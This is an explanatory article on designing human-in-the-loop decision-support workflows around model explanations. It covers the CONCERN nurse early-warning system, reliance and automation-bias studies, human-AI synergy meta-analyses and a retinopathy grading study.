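# Human-in-the-loop decision support: designing the workflow around a model's explanation

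## The parts of a decision-support workflow and how to tell whether it works

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these tools to identify patients who may soon get worse, child-protection agencies use them to screen calls, and courts use them when setting bail. The decision stays with a person partly because institutions want someone answerable for the result and partly because the law requires human oversight in some fields. Many tools also display an explanation, which is anything intended to show why the model gave its output, such as a list of the factors that raised a score.

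The prediction and its explanation are part of a longer workflow, which includes what appears on the screen, when, and to whom; what the person is allowed to do about it; what the software records; and what anyone reports back afterwards. Each of these is a design choice, even when nobody made it deliberately.

### A nurse with a risk score

CONCERN is an early warning system that two health systems in the northeastern United States tested between 2020 and 2022. Its model estimates whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within the next 24 hours, largely from how nurses behave. A worried nurse takes vital signs more often, adds comments, withholds a drug or writes an extra note, sometimes before the measurements look bad. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for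 turning records of this behavior into a score.

Suppose a man arrives on the ward on Monday morning. He has no score for the first 24 hours. On Tuesday a coloured icon appears beside his name in the patient list, the first screen a nurse sees after logging in. The icon is green for low risk, yellow for increased risk and red for high risk, and the software updates it every hour. To avoid too many alarms, the developers planned the cut-offs so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. The man's colour therefore depends partly on how many warnings the developers thought a ward could handle, and different cut-offs could change it without any change to the model.

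Every nurse and prescriber on his team can see the icon, and it never interrupts them. Double-clicking it opens another screen that shows the factors behind the score and how the score has changed over the past 72 hours. A nurse in a hurry can act on the colour without opening this explanation.

The designer also chooses when the nurse sees the colour. Here the icon is on the screen at login, so the nurse will often know the colour before reaching the bedside. This is close to a one-step workflow, in which the person sees the case and the model's output together. In a two-step workflow, the nurse would examine the man and record a judgement before seeing the colour.

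With CONCERN, the nurse may do anything the hospital's existing rules allow, including nothing, because the hospitals did not change their procedures for escalating care. Other tools require a response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a pop-up alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Doctors chose "override" in 59.6% of cases and had to pick a reason from a list, most often that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. A doctor who picks that reason is postponing the recommendation more than rejecting it. Strictly, an override is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, so clicking "override" does not always count as one. Even an override in this strict sense can still be good care. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*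 lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the causes of overrides.

What people can learn later depends on what the workflow records. When an icon requires no response, the system doesn't record what the nurse thought before seeing it. However, CONCERN's software has a silent mode that computes and logs scores without displaying them, so researchers can compare periods with and without the display.

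The last part is outcome feedback, which means telling the decision-maker afterwards what the correct answer was. This is difficult for a deterioration warning. If a doctor visits a patient because of a red icon and the patient recovers, nobody can be certain whether he would have got worse without the visit.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units to show the CONCERN icon or continue usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% after adjustment. The trial protocol had counted these transfers as a bad outcome, but they would also be expected to rise if staff were acting on warnings. The results give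 good reason to use CONCERN, but because the trial compared the whole system with usual care, they don't show whether the colours, the hourly updates, the shared view or the list of factors made the difference.

### Kinds of explanation

The list of factors behind CONCERN's icon belongs to a large family. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, sort explanations by the question a user might ask. "Why this prediction?" calls for a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk at 4% and this man's at 19%. The attribution divides the 15-point difference among the inputs:

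- extra vital-sign checks overnight: +7
- a withheld blood-pressure drug: +5
- additional nursing notes: +4
- no as-needed medication: −1

These numbers are invented, but the format is common. They show only how the model calculated its output. The nurse may have withheld the drug because the man's blood pressure was already low, so the +5 does not mean that withholding it endangered him.

LIME and SHAP are two common methods for producing such scores. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its weights as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, treating the inputs as the players. For images, related methods overlay a heatmap showing which regions most affected the output.

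A tool can also show similar past cases that had the same predicted outcome. Or it can show a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. This suits a patient or loan applicant who wants to know what to change. A global explanation approximates the whole model with something simpler, such as a short decision tree. Language models can also write a rationale in ordinary prose. Liao and Varshney stress that most techniques for explaining a complex model after the fact are approximations. An approximation can misdescribe what the model computed.

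Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a perfectly rational decision-maker who already had the case and the model's output would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is derived from those two. Real people are short of time and attention, so an explanation may help them notice what they would otherwise miss. Its value then depends on whether the workflow gives them the time and motive to look at it.

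### Reliance, trust and bias

Overreliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. These terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that reported trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

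Clinicians' trust in advice can differ from their decisions to accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians trusted these less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Someone who saw only the trust ratings would have concluded that the clinicians could spot bad advice. They also rejected 16% of the correct recommendations. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the acceptance figure is, if anything, too low. These rates should not be applied to real wards, because no hospital would knowingly install a tool that is wrong more than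 half the time.

How much people say they rely on an AI system is also a weak guide to how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so stated reliance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in behaviour.

Part of the problem is anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 how people start from an initial value and adjust away from it too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies this to AI advice, with the model's answer as the starting point. In a two-step workflow, the starting point is the person's own first answer, so this order may change the direction of the bias without removing it.

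Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking carefully. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier automation research, covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a nurse becomes less vigilant because an icon is green. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation.

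A 2023 reader study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured errors of commission in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was right. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The AI product did not exist, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged readers to rely on it, so the size of the effect is specific to this set-up. The design less easily explains why experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

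### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical test, researchers know the correct answer to each of 100 cases, and each case has two possible answers. Working alone, the person gets 70 right and the tool gets 80. When they work together, the person follows the tool on 72 of its 80 right answers and overrides it on 6 of its 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one gives the right one, so the pair gets 72 + 6 = 78 right.

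Augmentation is how much better the person does with the tool than alone, here 78 − 70 = +8 points. Synergy is the gain of the person and tool together over whichever does better alone, here the tool, so it is 78 − 80 = −2 points. Augmentation is the relevant measure if nobody would let the tool decide by itself. If letting it do so is a real option, negative synergy is a reason to choose that option, unless the person catches rare errors that are especially serious.

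Synergy can be positive or negative in real experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one that used the same interface and equally accurate tools for different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the tool 73% and the two together 69%. Augmentation was therefore positive, at 14 points above people alone, but synergy was negative, at 4 points below the tool alone. On classifying birds, people scored 81%, the tool 73% and the two together 90%, so both measures were +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the tool. The hotel-review pattern is more typical. In the latest pooled results, from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), augmentation is positive and synergy is negative on average.

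A hospital or court cannot get either figure from a log of how often its staff agreed with the tool. In the example the person agreed on 86 cases, 72 where the tool was right and 14 where it was wrong, and overrode it on the other 14. The same 86% agreement rate is compatible with very different results:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Score | Augmentation | Synergy |
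|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 66 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 66 | −4 | −14 |
| The example | 72 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 78 | +8 | −2 |
| Best case | 80 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 94 | +24 | +14 |

A manager who saw only a 14% override rate couldn't tell which of these rows applied. Accuracy can vary even more than it does here. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time, where their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

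Agreement is also misleading because people often agree with a tool when they would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases reveal nothing about reliance. Identifying them requires recording each person's judgement before they see the tool's answer, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a workflow of two or more steps.

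Suppose the person in the example had written down an answer before seeing the tool's, and that both were right on 58 cases, only the tool on 22, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. If the person keeps the answer whenever the two agree, the tool can change the person's answer in only 34 of the 100 cases. The person would reach 78 correct by switching to the tool's answer on 14 of the 22 cases where it alone was right and keeping their own on 6 of the 12 where it alone was wrong.

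Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the share of these disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. Here that is 14 + 6 = 20 out of 34, or 59%. If we assume, generously, that the case files contain enough information to work out who is right every time, an ideal decision-maker would side with the tool on 22 of the 34 and score 92. By that standard, the person relied on the tool slightly too little. Yet the person went along with 14 of the tool's 20 errors, which is heavy overreliance by the usual definition.

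Splitting the loss in two resolves this apparent contradiction. Someone who sided with the tool 20 times, but always in the best cases, would score 90. So of the 14 points between 92 and 78, 2 come from the wrong overall level of reliance and 12 from siding with the tool in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the larger part discrimination loss. Telling people how accurate a tool is may correct a level of reliance that is too high or too low. But to distinguish its good advice from its bad, people have to examine each case, and they need time, information and a reason to do so.

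Even with the model and its explanation held fixed, the rest of the workflow might matter a good deal. This includes who judges first, whether the person can compare several predictions, how an override works, when a warning appears, and whether the person ever learns the outcome. For hospital warnings, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* suggests that effectiveness may depend more on the complete path from data to clinical response than on the accuracy of the algorithm alone. Testing that idea takes experiments that change one step at a time, including the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages for this reason, since a gain that appears when both arrive together may come entirely from the prediction.

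## Adding an explanation and changing nothing else

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers can give two groups of people the same cases and predictions, and show the explanation to only one group. If they assign people at random and the groups are large enough, a difference between the groups' decisions must come from the explanation. Many experiments don't allow this comparison because their control group sees neither the predictions nor the explanation.

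### The average effect

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, but not on the same scale. Some counted correct answers, for instance, while others measured the size of errors. To combine them, the researchers converted every comparison into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores:

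g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. J is slightly below 1, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N people in total, and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences.

Suppose people alone get 70 cases right out of 100 on average, people with a tool get 75, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, and with 20 people in each group the small-sample correction lowers g from 0.50 to 0.49. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five-case difference would give a g of about 0.25. So g makes different experiments comparable, but converting it into extra correct diagnoses requires knowing the standard deviation.

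On this scale, augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. About half of the 370 results came from conditions that displayed an explanation, and those conditions did not differ significantly from the rest on either measure. Displaying the model's confidence made no significant difference either. Synergy did vary with who was better alone, averaging 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

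That advice may go too far. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in synergy, so nearly all of it came from real differences between the experiments. An average close to zero can therefore include explanations that help in some settings and do harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depended on other features of the experiment, but they had too few studies to test this.

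They also compared conditions with and without explanations across different experiments, which may have used different tasks and people. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues is closer to the question because it compared predictions accompanied by explanations with predictions alone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*: explanations based on features or rules often fail to improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves.

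Most of the systems in these analyses were predictive models from before the spread of chatbots. AutoAnalysis, the October 2026 update from Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI, so it offers no direct evidence about risk scores like CONCERN's. Language models search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the analysis is updated as new papers appear. The October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. Augmentation is 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure comes from only 171 results because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

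This time, augmentation was larger in conditions where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), although the researchers report no such association for synergy. They call all their findings about moderators, the features of an experiment that might make an effect larger or smaller, exploratory. This is partly because they tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive. But a p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after a strict correction for about two dozen tests, so chance is probably not the main problem.

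The main problem is that nobody assigned explanations to experiments at random. AutoAnalysis also finds that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, and that people gained more when the AI was better than they were. If researchers who display explanations tend to recruit professionals and use strong models, their results would look better even if participants ignored the explanations. The analysis examines one moderator at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effects of participants and models. Small experiments also reported larger augmentation than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

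An association that holds for language model explanations may not hold for heatmaps. A language model's explanation may contain much of the work itself, such as the steps of a solution, whereas a heatmap only highlights parts of the input.

### When people learn the right answer

In most of these experiments, people had no way to discover when the tool was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found outcome feedback in only ten. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

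The researchers then estimated synergy separately for conditions with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability under their model.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 results |
| Conditions with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 results | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 results |

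The bottom row suggests how the 2024 analysis could find no effect of explanations. Weighting the two figures by the number of results gives an average of about −0.22 for the conditions with explanations, almost the same as the overall synergy of −0.23. This is only a rough check, because a meta-analysis weights results differently, but it illustrates how a possible benefit in a few studies can disappear when they are averaged with many studies that don't show it.

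The proposed mechanism is plausible. Suppose a doctor sees a heatmap with every X-ray and learns the correct diagnosis afterwards. She may eventually notice that the model is usually wrong when the heatmap highlights the edge of the image. She could not learn this without the diagnoses, and the heatmaps give her more information for judging when the model is wrong. One result fits this account. Among conditions with explanations, the evidence favoured an effect of feedback by a factor of 21, but among those without explanations it slightly favoured no effect.

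However, the 0.30 estimate is weak, because its interval includes zero and its 24 results come from ten papers at most. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so something else those few papers share could explain their better results. For example, researchers may be more likely to give feedback in tasks that people can learn quickly. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out a combination of moderators or a factor nobody recorded.

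If learning is responsible, people should also improve as a session goes on. Most papers report only an average over all cases, which hides any improvement. In the three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that learning from outcomes can fail badly. Its two experiments, with 223 physicians in all, used a fictitious drug for a fictitious disease. In the first, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience each saw 60 patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70%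 of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and to 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. So they greatly overestimated the drug's effectiveness only in the group they had nearly always treated.

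At those rates, a physician treats about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" patients. About 19 of the "high" patients and about 14 of the "low" patients then recover. Anyone who only counts recoveries will think the labels are correct, although the physician's choices produced the difference. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare treated patients across the two groups, and do the same for untreated patients. But the "high" group has only about three untreated patients, and there is an even chance that none of them recovers, which would make the drug look better than it is.

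The second experiment used a drug that had no effect. The physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

This doesn't contradict the re-analysis outright, because the labels came without explanations and Berger and colleagues found no benefit from feedback in that case. They expect feedback to help mainly when it is accurate and quick and the case has informative features, but these patients had no features except the label. Still, hospital feedback is often more like the feedback in this experiment than like a quiz that reveals the correct answer. The doctor learns only what happened after one course of action, and the tool's advice influenced the choice of that action.

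Marusich and colleagues' experiment on persuasive explanations comes closer to testing explanations and feedback together. They recruited 320 people online and asked them to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation that the model had been asked to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. All participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 test cases.

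Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. People followed the model more often after reading a neutral explanation than after seeing only the prediction. The extremely persuasive version did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and it slowed them down. In an exploratory analysis, most of the additional reliance seems to have occurred in cases where the model was wrong.

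People can follow a fairly accurate model more often without showing a clear gain in accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 70% of cases and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the cases where it is right and lose 1.5 from the others, for a net gain of 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. That gain disappears if the increase is concentrated on the wrong predictions.

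Because every participant received feedback, the experiment can't isolate its effect. It does show that feedback was not enough to make these explanations useful, at least within 20 cases. A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups: explanations only, feedback only, both or neither. The explanations also date from March 2025. Marusich and colleagues generated new ones with later models and expect much the same results because the texts were similar, but they have not tested the new ones on people.

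### The prediction first, then the explanation

Another way to isolate the explanation's effect is to reveal it last. In the staged experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a grid of shapes. They first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, and finally saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap.

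| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the prediction, but their confidence didn't increase. Adding the explanation raised only their confidence. It also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. On cases where the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

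With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The staged order may also have put explanations at a disadvantage, because students had already answered twice before they saw one. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 100 students worked on similar puzzles and saw all their information at once. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference.

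Then the same researchers tried verbal logic problems from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and got a very different result. They gave 80 students ten problems each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also read its explanation got 72.5%, which is higher than the AI's own 60%. Nobody measured how students would have done alone, so we don't know whether there was synergy, but the comparison between the groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

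The 24-point gain has two parts. With explanations, students accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers instead of 62.5%, which added about 16 points to their score. They also found the right solution in 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 27.5%, which added another 8 points. So, unlike the persuasive explanations, these explanations reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

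One possible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument about a verbal problem line by line, but must first translate a paragraph about shapes back into shapes. This remains a guess, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations and ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT ones, which may simply have been better. Explanations by human experts were also verbal, but they raised the LSAT score only to 55.5%, significantly less than ChatGPT-5's did, so the verbal format cannot fully explain the contrast.

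### Tests with clinicians

Doctors have more expertise to check a tool against than students solving puzzles do, so an explanation might help them spot a model that is reasoning badly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some cases with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned which clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

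Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps may have reduced this loss by about two points, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protected clinicians from the biased model's errors, although it can't rule out a protective effect large enough to matter. It tested only image heatmaps of the kind available in 2023.

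Visual annotations on brain scans helped more. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Fifty participants were radiologists, and the rest were doctors from other fields or trainees. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with a prediction and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that contained a bleed.

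*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports some results of the trial, which The Lancet Digital Health published in 2026. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI to about 88%. However, this odds ratio does not isolate the effect of the annotations, because it includes any effect of the prediction alone. It also excludes the scans on which the advice was wrong. Reading time did not fall significantly.

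The trial's other main finding, that underreliance did more harm than overreliance, depends partly on the accuracy of the tool. The advice was right on 40 of the 50 scans (80%). A reader who rejects 15% of the right advice gets six scans wrong, while a reader who accepts half of the wrong advice gets five wrong. With a less accurate tool, the same rates would make overreliance the bigger problem.

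An annotation on a brain scan may be unusually helpful because it marks a spot that the radiologist can check for blood. A heatmap on an X-ray is harder to check, because a region can affect the model's output without containing any sign of disease.

Visual detail does not always help experts, though. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), researchers from MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared predictions alone with three kinds of explanation for skin disease: similar images, heatmaps and text from a language model. All three made laypeople more accurate, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. The text was especially persuasive and increased laypeople's confidence even when the model was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw only the prediction.

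Several differences between the studies could explain why the brain-scan and skin-disease results diverge. The radiologists were looking for one thing in a known kind of image, while the clinicians in the skin study had to list possible diseases. The form of a language model's explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists were most accurate when the model reasoned step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well.

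### How much an explanation could help at best

An experiment may find that explanations make no difference for at least two reasons. The explanations may have been poor, or there may have been little left for any explanation to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes distinguishing these cases by calculating the largest possible gain from an explanation.

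As the previous section mentioned, an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who can see both the case and the prediction. Comparing how well that user does with and without the explanation would therefore always put its potential value at zero. An explanation can only help real people use more of the information in the case, so the upper limit on its potential value has to be calculated from that information.

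Suppose people have to decide whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake, and half of them are fake. With invented numbers, the method goes like this:

1. Define the possible truths, the possible actions and the score for each combination. Here a correct judgement scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.
2. Calculate the best score available to someone who knows only how common fakes are. That person can do no better than 50%.
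3. Calculate the score of an ideal user who reads every review, knows how each pattern of words relates to the truth, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Say this is 90%.
4. Subtract the second number from the third. The ceiling is 40 points.
5. Ask real people to judge the reviews with the prediction but without the explanation. Then calculate how well an ideal user could do by seeing only their judgements. If the answer is 70%, people have already captured 20 of the 40 points, and 20 remain.
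6. Show the explanation to a random half of a new group and compare the halves. If it adds 5 points, real users have obtained a quarter of what remained.

In symbols, the score in step 3 is

R = E over cases x of [ max over actions a of E( u(a, s) | x ) ]

where s is the truth, u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the truth is s, and E denotes an average. The ideal user works out the average score of each action for a given case, takes the best action, and repeats this for every case.

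This formula doesn't include the explanation, so the ceiling is the same however good the explanation is. The ceiling measures how much room the task leaves for improvement. To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues give the ideal user people's judgements and the explanation, but not the case itself. If the score is higher than in step 5, the explanation directly conveys something that people had missed.

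They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and their unaided judgements reached only about a fifth of the ceiling. Heatmaps that highlighted influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. The rounded figures imply a ceiling of about 50 points, of which people reached 10 unaided, so the heatmaps added roughly a quarter of the remaining 40.

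In the control condition, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence interval of 3 to 10 overlaps with the interval of 7 to 13 for the real heatmaps, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanation. Perhaps any highlighting made people look harder at the text, or made the tool seem more credible so that they followed it more often. The method measures only how much people gain, so it can't show which of these happened.

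In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The researchers had tried four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. The re-analysis suggests that accuracy changed so little because people can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a book, and almost none of the explanations added information that people's judgements didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

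A meta-analysis that includes both experiments would average a substantial gain with a gain of about zero, so its result would depend on how many researchers had chosen each kind of task. The lack of an average effect in the 2024 analysis is therefore weak evidence about any particular tool. A hospital considering adding an explanation to a tool could first run the tool without it on past cases with known outcomes, and see whether staff are missing information that the records contain.

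The method also bears on a dispute about what makes explanations useful. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the recommendation, as an annotation on a brain scan might. Guo and colleagues disagree. A note that the model is often wrong for a certain type of patient doesn't help a doctor verify the recommendation for the patient at hand, but it can still prompt her to rely more on her own knowledge. The LSAT result fits Fok and Weld's view, since readers could check the argument, but it doesn't show that explanations help only through verification.

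The ceiling is an estimate, and it is harder to calculate for images and long texts. Almost every scan is unique, so an ideal user who had memorised the data would get every answer right. To avoid this, the researchers group similar cases, so the ceiling depends partly on the grouping. People may also have information that the model lacks, as a nurse does after talking to a patient, and a ceiling based on the records alone would then be too low. Guo and colleagues test for this by giving the ideal user the staff's own decisions along with the records. If the score rises, the staff have information that isn't in the records, and the higher score becomes the ceiling.

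## Eye-disease screening in a reading study and in working clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early, so many health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and look for signs such as small bleeds and yellowish deposits. Google developed a model that grades these photographs. Google's researchers had eye doctors use the model with and without heatmaps, and later watched nurses use it in Thai clinics.

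### The reading study

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients. The grades were no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which abnormal new blood vessels threaten sight. The doctors graded some images unaided, some with a bar chart of the model's score for each grade, and the rest with both the bar chart and a heatmap. Comparing the two kinds of assistance isolates the heatmap's effect, which may be why Google's white paper on explanations cites the study.

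The researchers checked the answers against grades that retina specialists had settled by discussion. These are the averages for spotting disease that was moderate or worse:

| | Unaided | Model's grades | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes detected (sensitivity) | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Other eyes correctly cleared (specificity) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs show moderate or worse disease. At these rates, the model's grades help doctors find about eight more of the 100, and cause four or five more false alarms among the other 900. With the heatmap added, doctors find one more and raise about five further false alarms. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of assistance overlap, so the small differences between them may be due to chance. Sayres and colleagues concluded that for most cases the heatmap added nothing to the grades.

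The benefit of assistance depended on the reader's specialty. General ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model alone and matched it with assistance, as co-author Ehsan Rahimy explained in Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). Retina specialists matched the model when working alone and beat it with assistance.

The bar chart could help even when the model's top answer was wrong. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, show a photograph of an eye with moderate disease, which two of three unaided doctors graded as healthy. The model also scored "no retinopathy" highest but gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw its scores graded the eye correctly. This is one selected example with only a few doctors, but it suggests how a prediction can prompt a closer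 look without a heatmap.

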